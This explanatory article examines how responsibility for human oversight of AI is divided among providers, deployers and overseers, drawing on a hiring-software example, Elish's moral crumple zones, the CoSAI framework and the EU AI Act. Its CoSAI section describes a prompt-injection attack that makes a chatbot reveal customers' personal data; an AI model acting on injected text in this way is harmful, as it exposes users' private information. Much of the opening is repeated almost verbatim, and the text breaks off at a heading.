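# Shared responsibility for human oversight of AI: how regulators divide the duties and what proof they expect

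## What it means to share responsibility for an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system consists of the arrangements that let people understand it, monitor it, correct its outputs or stop it. Several parties usually take part, since one organisation builds the system, another uses it, and a particular employee checks its outputs. A shared-responsibility model assigns each party responsibility for particular parts of the system and its use. Legislators write these models into statutes, companies write them into contracts, and supervisory authorities and standards bodies add guidance.

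Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications. A woman with ten years' experience applies to manage a store. Her CV has a two-year gap from when she was caring for her father. The software, trained on records of past recruits, gives her a low score because of the gap. A recruiter with a long list to clear that afternoon approves the rejection, and nobody at the chain ever finds out that she would have been good at the job.

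The software company here is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the overseer, the person whose job is to watch the system or check its outputs.

Provider and deployer are terms from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which gives each separate duties. The definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are broad enough that a provider need not have written any code or charge any money. One company can hold both roles. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) describes how Amazon built its own tool to pick the top five candidates out of hundreds of applicants and reportedly found that it favoured men. A company that built such a tool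 and used it in the EU under its own name would be both provider and deployer. The Act also uses the word "operator" for both kinds of company, while engineers and accident investigators use it for the person at the controls.

### Doing the task, answering for it, paying for it

"Who was responsible for the rejection?" can mean at least three things. It may be about tasks. The recruiter had to read the application, and the software company had to test its product on people with unusual careers. It may be about accountability, the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a court. Or it may be about liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm.

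People often treat responsibility, answerability and liability as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay hides other useful parts of responsibility, such as answerability. Constantino notes that legal scholars variously use "accountability" to mean responsibility, answerability or liability, and that the AI Act does not define the word.

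The distinction matters most when an organisation delegates. The chain can give the recruiter the task of checking, but the chain remains accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who approves three hundred of a system's proposals in an eight-hour day, which allows about a minute and a half for each. The book treats the reviewer as a control, comparable to a brake or an alarm, that the deployer must install and maintain. Under data protection law the organisation still answers for the decisions, and the book treats a long series of hurried approvals as evidence that the control has failed. It offers this as a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that runs an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

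### Why the system cannot answer for itself

Software can do some of the checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes technology in its framework for oversight, such as an automated warning when a key measure goes outside its limits. The supermarket chain could run a second program that compares rejection rates for men and women and flags a difference, and it might well do this better than any recruiter.

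An AI system cannot be held responsible for harm. It owns nothing with which to pay damages, and no regulator can fine it or summon it to a hearing. English law starts from this position. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how private law applies to new technology, takes it as a premise that AI has no legal personality and so cannot bear legal responsibility for physical or economic harm, though people and businesses can. Any share of responsibility assigned to "the system" therefore has to fall on those who designed it, sold it or chose to run it.

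California applies the same idea to civil lawsuits, under a rule in force since 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows other defences, including evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity. A chain sued in California could therefore argue that the software company was at fault, and the software company could argue the same about the chain.

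Legislators could change this by giving AI systems legal personality, an option raised by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reported that the commission was worried about "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. The commission thought that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant the step. If legislators took it, Constantino warns, developers and deployers could escape responsibility by presenting their systems as independent actors.

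### Three forms of oversight

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, from 2019, name three approaches to oversight, and the names have stuck.

With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each output before it takes effect. For example, a recruiter reads every proposed rejection and must approve it before the email is sent.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself, and a person monitors it and can step in. The software sends the rejections while the recruiter watches a dashboard and can halt the run or reverse a result.

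With a *human in command*, a person decides whether and how to use the system. This person is more likely to be the chain's head of personnel than the recruiter. She might allow the software for seasonal shelf-stacking jobs, forbid it for managers, and withdraw it if complaints mount. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for emergencies, proposes a similar arrangement for drone swarms, in which people control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally significant classifications, and leave individual drone movements to the machines.

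The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards oversight of a running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output does harm (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). But even approving every output is not enough, because a recruiter who sees one application at a time cannot notice that the software marks down carers in general. Somebody has to look at hundreds of results together, and somebody has to be able to retrain the model or take it out of use. Gaube and colleagues therefore put separate layers of oversight around a system: people who correct single outputs as they appear (the only role the recruiter can fill), developers who watch its behaviour over weeks, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

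Every form of human oversight that relies on a person's attention is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A recruiter with this bias approves a bad rejection because the software proposed it, and the EDPS considers that decision to be in effect automated.

### The responsibility gap

Responsibility for most machines is not hard to divide. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine has a flaw. For example, someone who burns the house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The rule depends on control, because a person can fairly bear responsibility only if she knows the relevant facts, can freely form a decision, and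 has suitable alternatives to choose from. The manufacturer hands control to the user by providing an operating manual that explains what the machine will do.

Matthias argues that learning machines break this handover because nobody can write the manual. In conventional software, a programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix every error. A neural network stores its knowledge in numerical weights that no one can read directly, so the maker can only run test cases and check the output. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to predict, because it learns by trial and error and so must make errors. His example is lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at a financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's operator did nothing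 wrong. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where nobody has enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it.

Matthias rejects the idea that a person should check the work of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist. If every machine could have an expert minder, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." He thinks supervision is also impossible where the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow.

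The argument is strong against the view that a human checker solves every problem, but weaker as proof that nobody is responsible. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. Similar reasoning can apply to the hiring case. The software company could not have foreseen this applicant's rejection, but it could have measured how often its product rejects people with career gaps and told the chain. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that any single result is right. That is true, but a duty to test and warn does not require that guarantee. Many current products also stop learning before release, so their makers can at least test the version they sell. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a handbook chapter,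 treats whether the gap exists as an open question.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later divided the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises. In a culpability gap, there is no one to blame. In gaps of moral and of public accountability, no one can explain why the harm happened. In a gap of active responsibility, no one is in a position to prevent it. These gaps call for different remedies. Good records, for example, might let those in the chain explain the rejection without giving anyone the power to prevent it.

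### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility for an accident is unclear, people usually look for someone to blame, and the person nearest the machine is easy to find. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

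Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the chain of events, but newspapers still reported human error.

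Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. American coverage focused on the pilots. Elish observes that, under the rules for certifying autopilots, the software had worked correctly once it gave the pilots the specified time to take over, so only the humans could have failed. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible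 for the flight, however much of it a computer controls. Elish writes that control has spread out but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly."

Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her evidence is a handful of accidents and the press coverage of them, mostly American, so it can show how the pattern works but not how common it is. She also describes a case in which the blame went to the software and its manufacturer rather than the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The harm came to light slowly, and the technicians had no means of detecting the fault.

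The recruiter's position is closer to that of the Air France pilots than that of the Therac-25 technicians. She had access to the application, and it is easy to say in hindsight that she should have read it. It is harder to tell afterwards whether she had the time, or the authority to overrule the software. The EDPS warns that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right, and that organisations should not add a human to deflect accountability.

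### A share for everyone, and nobody to answer

Spreading responsibility beyond the recruiter may be fairer, but it raises an old objection that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, each can point to the others. Elish notes that Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, where the number of programmers and executives involved obscured the part that key individuals had played. Blame reached the manufacturer in that case, but was hard to assign to individuals within the company.

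The parties have reasons to let this happen. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's record of a discussion among industry, government and academic representatives, reports that developers wanted to avoid liability for what deployers do, deployers wanted to avoid liability for what they cannot control, and users felt so remote from the controls that they felt less responsible. Responsibility taken from one party also does not automatically pass to another. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system left overseers with six options, four, two or only one. Participants did not assign more responsibility to the AI's developer when the overseers had fewer options.

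This objection seems to me strongest against vague sharing, in which everyone is responsible for safety in general.

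## What it means to share responsibility for an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements that let people understand the system, monitor it, correct its outputs or stop it. Several parties usually take part, since one organisation builds the system, another uses it, and an individual employee checks its outputs. A shared-responsibility model sets out which party is responsible for which part of the system and its use. Legislators write these models into statutes, companies write them into contracts, and supervisory authorities and standards bodies add guidance.

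Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications. A woman applies to manage a store. She has ten years' experience, but her CV has a two-year gap from when she cared for her father. The software's makers trained it on records of past recruits, and it gives her a low score because of the gap. A recruiter with a long list to clear that afternoon approves the rejection, and nobody at the chain ever finds out that she would have been good at the job.

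The software company here is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The recruiter is the overseer, the person whose job is to watch the system or check its outputs.

The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which gives each separate duties. The Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are broad. Someone can be a provider without writing any code or charging any money, and one company can hold both roles. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) recounts that Amazon built its own tool to pick the top five candidates out of hundreds of applicants and reportedly found that it favoured men. A company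 that built such a tool and used it in the EU under its own name would be both provider and deployer. The Act also uses the word "operator" for both kinds of company, while engineers and accident investigators use it for the person at the controls.

### Doing the task, answering for it, paying for it

The question "Who was responsible for the rejection?" can be about tasks, accountability or liability. The recruiter's task was to read the application, and the software company's was to test its product on people with unusual careers. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator or a court. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm.

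People often treat the different senses of responsibility as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay hides other useful aspects of responsibility, such as answerability. Constantino notes that legal scholars variously take "accountability" to mean responsibility, answerability or liability, and that the AI Act does not define the word.

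The distinction matters most when an organisation delegates. The chain can give the recruiter the task of checking, but the chain remains accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who handles three hundred of a system's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about a minute and a half for each. The book treats such a reviewer as a control that the deployer must provide so that someone can stop or override the system. Under data protection law the organisation still answers for the decisions, and the book treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed. It offers this as a proposition, because no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that runs an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

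### Why the system cannot answer for itself

Software can do some of the checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes technology in its framework for oversight, such as a system that automatically alerts people when a key measure goes out of bounds. The supermarket chain could run a second program to compare rejection rates for men and women and flag a difference, which the program might well do better than any recruiter.

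But the second program cannot be held responsible for anything. It has no assets to pay damages, and no regulator can fine it or summon it to a hearing. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how private law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law. AI therefore cannot bear legal responsibility for physical or economic harm, but people and businesses can, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Any "system's share" of the responsibility has to fall on those who designed the system, sold it or chose to run it.

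California applies the same idea to civil lawsuits through a rule that, according to the law firm Baker Botts, has been in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows other defences, including evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity. If the applicant sued in California, the chain could not argue that the software acted autonomously, but the chain and the software company could each present evidence that the other was at fault.

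Legislators could change this by giving AI systems legal personality, an option raised by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which reviews the law and recommends reforms. *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (Legal Cheek, 2025) reports that the commission was worried that "liability gaps" might open, where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. The commission thought that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant the step. Taking it could also let developers and deployers escape responsibility by presenting their systems as fully autonomous, a risk Constantino warns about.

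### Three forms of oversight

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, from 2019, name three approaches to oversight, and the names have stuck.

With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each output before it takes effect. For example, a recruiter reads every rejection the system proposes, and no email is sent until the recruiter approves it.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The software sends the rejections, and the recruiter watches a dashboard and can halt the run or reverse a result.

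With a *human in command*, a person decides whether and how to use the system. This is more likely to be the chain's head of personnel than the recruiter. She might allow the software for seasonal shelf-stacking jobs, forbid it for management jobs, and withdraw it if complaints mount. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for managing crises, describes a similar arrangement for drone swarms, in which people control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and the morally significant classifications, while the machines control individual drone movements.

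The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight of a running system can be the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output does harm. But a recruiter who sees one application at a time cannot notice that the software marks down carers in general. Someone has to look at hundreds of results together, and someone has to be able to retrain the model or take it out of use. Gaube and colleagues therefore set out several layers of oversight: people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who watch the system's behaviour over days or weeks, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts.

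Every form of human oversight that relies on a person's attention is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For example, a recruiter might approve a bad rejection because the software proposed it. In the European Data Protection Supervisor's view, that decision is equivalent to an automated one.

### The responsibility gap

Dividing responsibility for most machines is not hard. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the ordinary rule that the operator answers for the consequences if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for them if the machine has a flaw. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The rule is based on control, because a person can fairly bear responsibility only if she knows the relevant facts, can freely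 form a decision, and has suitable alternatives to choose from. The manufacturer transfers control to the user through an operating manual that sets out what the machine will do.

Matthias argues that learning machines break this handover because nobody can write the manual. In conventional software, a programmer writes every instruction and can find and fix every error. A neural network stores its knowledge in numerical weights that no one can read directly, so its maker can only check it by running test cases. A system that keeps learning in use is even harder to predict, because it learns by trial and error and so must make errors. In his example, lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias uses the term "responsibility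 gap" for such cases, where nobody has enough control over the machine's action to assume responsibility for it.

Matthias rejects the suggestion that a person should simply check the machine's work. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer, which is meant for places that have no experienced pathologist. If every machine could have an expert supervisor, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." He thinks supervision is also impossible where the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow.

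The argument is strong against anyone who thinks a human checker solves every problem, but weaker as proof that nobody is responsible. In a footnote, Matthias makes the important concession that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly warning of the dangers. The software company in the hiring case could not have foreseen this applicant's rejection, but it could have measured how often its product rejects people with career gaps and told the chain. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that any single result is right. That is true, but a duty to test and warn does not require that guarantee. Philosophers have not settled whether the gap exists, and the handbook chapter *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* treats it as an open question.

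Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later distinguished four responsibility gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises. In a culpability gap, no one is to blame. In the moral and public accountability gaps, no one can explain why the outcome occurred. In an active responsibility gap, no one is in a position to prevent the harm. These gaps call for different remedies. For example, good records might let those in the chain explain the rejection without giving anyone the power to prevent it.

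### The moral crumple zone

When no one is clearly responsible for an accident, people usually look for someone to blame, and often choose the person nearest the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which makes the technology look faultless.

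One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. A clogged pipe had started the chain of events. It had been causing problems for weeks while managers kept the reactor running, but newspapers reported the accident as human error.

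Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became too extreme for the computer to treat as valid, and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the angle. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

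American coverage focused on the pilots. Elish observes that under the certification rules, autopilot software works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so only the humans could have failed. She writes that control has spread out but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly." US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it a computer controls.

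Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, and she accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her evidence is a handful of accidents and the press coverage of them, mostly American, so it shows how the pattern works but not how common it is. She also describes a case in which the blame went to the software and its manufacturer rather than the operators. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The harm came to light slowly, and the technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' complaints of pain.

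The recruiter resembles the Air France pilots more than the Therac-25 technicians. The application was available to her, so anyone looking back can say she should have read it. It is harder to tell afterwards whether she had the time, or the authority to overrule the software. The EDPS warns that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right, and that organisations should not add a human to deflect accountability.

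### A share for everyone, and nobody to answer

Sharing responsibility may relieve an unfair burden on the recruiter, but it can also create what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, each can point to the others. Elish notes that Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, where the number of programmers and executives obscured the part that key individuals had played, even though blame did reach the manufacturer.

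*AI Governance Roundtable #1* (Norhashim) records a discussion in Singapore among people from industry, government and universities. They described developers who want no liability for what deployers do, deployers who want no liability for what they cannot control, and users so far removed from the controls that they feel less responsible. When one party loses control, people do not automatically see another as more responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system left overseers with six, four, two or only one option. Participants did not assign more responsibility to the system's developer when overseers had fewer options.

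The objection is strongest when sharing is vague and everybody is responsible for safety in general. It is weaker when each task has a named owner, which is why Gaube and colleagues want organisations to allocate oversight tasks explicitly. Participants at the Singapore roundtable asked whether limits on responsibility should follow degrees of control. That is an attractive test for choosing owners, because it would not hold the recruiter responsible for problems that only the software company could fix. But the parties can change how much control the others have. A software company that withholds its test results gives the chain less to act on, and a chain that allows ninety seconds per application leaves the recruiter almost no control. A fair division therefore has to count the control each party took away from the next as well as the control it kept.

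## An industry model taken from cloud computing

Cloud computing companies already divide duties with their customers according to what each side controls. A business that moves its records to a cloud service gives up control of the building, the machines and some of the software, but it still decides what to store there and who can open it. Each large cloud company publishes a "shared responsibility model" that sets out which security tasks remain with the customer.

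### Security of the cloud, security in the cloud

Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the company is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS guards the data centres and runs the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers. The customer protects its own data and decides who gets access to it.

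The division of duties depends on the type of service. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine (infrastructure as a service) has to update the operating system and configure the firewall. A customer who builds an application on the cloud company's tools (platform as a service) leaves the operating system to the cloud company but must secure the application. With a finished product such as email (software as a service), the customer mostly manages settings, data and access. The customer always keeps some duties, and Microsoft lists data, devices, accounts and access management as the customer's job for every type of service.

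Some duties apply to both parties, each for its own systems. AWS calls patching a shared control, for example, but AWS patches its infrastructure while customers patch their own operating systems and applications. An investigator can therefore find out who missed an update.

Splitting responsibility has weaknesses even in cloud computing. *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that customers often think the cloud company protects more than it does, and so leave necessary work undone. Customers usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure themselves, and the agency advises them to consider outside assessors' reports.

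### Five layers and eight roles

Microsoft adapted the shared responsibility model to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. The division of responsibility still depends on the product. Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application with its ready-made Copilot assistant, but on its Azure AI platform it shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning and integration. AI also complicates the division because, as Microsoft points out, what a user types strongly influences what the system produces.

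The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, expanded the three layers to five in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, approved on 26 May 2026. The framework is voluntary, and OASIS, the standards body that hosts the coalition, publishes it outside its standards track.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Sector rules, policies, training of users | End user/organisation | AI policy, risk register, training records |
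| Information | Data, and who or what may use it | End user/organisation; model provider | Data protection assessments, records of where data came from |
| Application | The product built on the model | Application developer; agent platform provider | Safety tests, tests of human override |
| Platform | The services that host and run the model | Cloud or platform provider; model provider | Outside audit reports, guardrail settings |
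| Model provider | Training and supply of the model | Model provider | Model documentation, results of test attacks |

CoSAI's central rule is that "there should be exactly one accountable party per component." A layer contains several components, so one row of the table can name two parties without breaking the rule. The accountable party need not do the work itself. For example, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for user training and the organisation accountable for it.

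The framework also describes eight roles, and one company can fill several. If the software company in the hiring case built its product on another firm's language model, that firm is the model provider and the software company is the application developer. The EU AI Act, however, would call the software company the provider of the hiring system. Other businesses may supply the data, run the model, rent out the computers or provide tools for building AI agents. At the supermarket chain, the compliance staff belong to "AI system governance" and the recruiter is an "AI system user".

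CoSAI wants verifiable evidence to support each assignment of responsibility. A model provider should supply at least a model card (a document on the model's intended use and test results), documentation of its training data, bias evaluations, the results of simulated attacks and a list of software components. A cloud company should supply a summary of its security tests, its commitments on responding to incidents, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines the company's controls over a period. Suppliers of agent platforms should also document how people can override an agent.

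These requests help a customer who cannot inspect a vendor's systems, but most of the documents can come from the vendor. The audit report is the only item on the minimum list that has to come from someone else.

### The chatbot that gave away personal data

CoSAI's example is a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means supplying text that the model treats as an instruction. The guardrails fail to stop the attack, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal data.

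The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses in the model card. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails, the checks on incoming text, and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The platform provider is responsible for isolating customers' systems from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot could reach, and having an incident plan.

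Assigning controls to specific parties works better than having the model provider blame the configuration while everyone else blames the model. Each party can fix the control assigned to it. The parties can also check most of these controls after an incident, for example by establishing whether the database let the chatbot read customers' addresses.

The division is less clear where one party's work depends on another's. If the organisation never classified the addresses as sensitive, the developer may have had no instruction to block them. CoSAI's more detailed table on prompts lists the documents that a chatbot retrieves as "shared" when the customer builds on a platform service, which complicates this example, where the chatbot retrieved the wrong data. The framework also has no method for deciding how much each failure contributed to the harm, which the people whose data leaked might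 need to know if they wanted compensation.

CoSAI also claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents", but it offers no trial or incident data to support this, and the chatbot example is a thought experiment.

### When every control works and the answer is wrong

After an incident, CoSAI wants organisations to ask which layer's controls failed, but an AI system can produce a bad result even when no control has failed.

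Suppose the supermarket chain gives the software company ten years of hiring records, and the software company uses them to fine-tune the language model (train it further for this task). Few of the managers in the records had career gaps. The recruiter then asks the system for applicants with a steady work history, and the woman who cared for her father gets a low score. The model works as documented, the records are accurate, and the recruiter's request seems reasonable. If any one of these had been different, the woman might have scored well. CoSAI can name an owner for the model, the records and the request, but its list of components doesn't include the score.

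Its closest entry is "model fine-tuning and customization", for which the model provider is accountable, the application developer is responsible and the organisation supports them. This division poorly reflects who has control, since the model provider may never see the hiring records. Another table in the same document assigns fine-tuning decisions to the customer of a platform service.

CoSAI's disclosures place fairness, bias detection, safety and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) outside the coalition's scope, but its framework still asks model providers for bias evaluations. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), CoSAI's announcement of the framework, also opens its case with a wrong answer rather than a security breach: Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. CoSAI argues that nobody at the airline was clearly responsible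 for deciding what the chatbot could promise. Someone with that responsibility might have set tighter limits, but assigning it would not show whether the error came from the model, the information the airline gave it or the passenger's question.

The recruiter's position is a bigger problem for human oversight. CoSAI describes users and governance staff as separate roles, but its accountability tables have a single column for "End User/Organization". The tables therefore don't show whether the chain or the recruiter is accountable for a hurried approval, the division that matters most for keeping the recruiter from becoming a moral crumple zone.

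A simpler version of the model places more of the burden on the user. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, an opinion piece from a professional association, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the platform to a dealer and the customer to a driver. The customer has to verify the output and, as the driver, is "ultimately responsible" for how the car is used. The comparison fits someone who asks a chatbot to write something unlawful, but it fits the recruiter poorly, because she cannot detect a bias against carers by looking at individual scores.

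### An earlier case for overlapping duties

Three years before CoSAI's framework, Brown (2023) started from a different assumption, that the parties in a supply chain have "differing but overlapping obligations". He was writing *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, before the EU had finished its AI Act and when the British government planned to rely on existing regulators. He advised those regulators to decide where to place duties by considering what information each party can supply, who has an incentive to deal with a risk, who can deal with it most effectively, and what contracts can and cannot assign.

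The division of responsibility depends on the supply chain. If a company only sends queries to another firm's model, only the developer can change the model or its training data, so Brown suggests a regulator could give the developer the main responsibility. If the company trains the system further on its own data, its changes may explain the system's behaviour. But it still needs to know how the developer trained and tested the original. Without that information, neither party can easily assess the whole system. The hiring example fits this description. Brown also discusses recruitment software built on a general-purpose model, and notes that the data protection and equality regulators might need to intervene at different points.

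Brown also uses a car example, but it supports the opposite conclusion from ISACA's. In 1916 a New York court held that the Buick Motor Company could not sell a car without testing its component parts. Neither the buyer nor the dealer had meaningful insight into how the car was made.

Overlapping duties have a drawback that appears in Brown's own evidence. In interviews, 27 AI practitioners consistently acknowledged harms but thought that dealing with them was somebody else's job. CoSAI's rule is a sensible response to that habit, and it suits a control that one party can operate, such as a limit on database access. It suits the hiring score less well, because the software company knows how the model behaves, the chain knows whom it rejected, and finding the pattern takes both. Requiring both companies to test and share results seems better here than naming a single owner.

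Some industry documents allow for shared responsibility. For the most autonomous AI agents, CoSAI gives "shared accountability" to the agent platform and the application developer. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, has a catalogue of 243 controls. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* reports that the catalogue assigns some controls to one party and marks others as shared.

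### How much weight a vendors' framework deserves

Companies that would carry these duties helped write them. CoSAI credits contributions from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others, but says the framework does not necessarily represent every member's views. In February 2026, OASIS (2026) listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and NVIDIA among the coalition's premier sponsors.

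Vendors know which party can operate which control, so their agreement on that is useful evidence. They also accepted some burdens, including model providers' accountability for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, which a framework written purely to protect those providers would hardly include. The framework deserves much less weight on who should bear the cost of harm. It leaves out consequences, fairness and most wrong answers, where vendors could have a lot to lose. These omissions do not prove bad faith, since the coalition works on security, but a customer should not treat the framework as a complete account of what a vendor owes.

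Sponsoring CoSAI also does not commit a company to describing its duties as CoSAI does. Microsoft tells customers that they "remain accountable" for mitigating prompt injection risks. This is compatible with CoSAI's division, in which the application developer builds the guardrails, but a customer who read only Microsoft's general page on shared responsibility would not learn that the model provider also has some of the responsibility.

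CoSAI acknowledges that its framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves them to regulation, contracts and internal policy. A customer can add consequences by writing the framework's assignments of responsibility, with remedies, into its contracts. But Brown warned that upstream suppliers are often larger than the companies that use their systems, and that smaller companies may be unable to negotiate their own terms, as had already happened with cloud services. The supermarket chain might get a good contract from a small software company, which might then fail to get the same promises from the firm that supplies its model. Brown reported that the EU institutions were planning to place legal duties on those upstream suppliers.

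## The EU AI Act: duties split between provider and deployer

The EU went ahead with those duties on suppliers, so the supermarket chain would not have to negotiate for everything. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, also gives duties to the organisations that buy and use AI systems. Its rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, whose purpose makes them subject to the Act's main design and use duties. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint people who can oversee it. Article 25 determines when a deployer takes on a provider's duties.

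These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and those for hiring software now start on 2 December 2027.

### Adding a human does not lower the risk class

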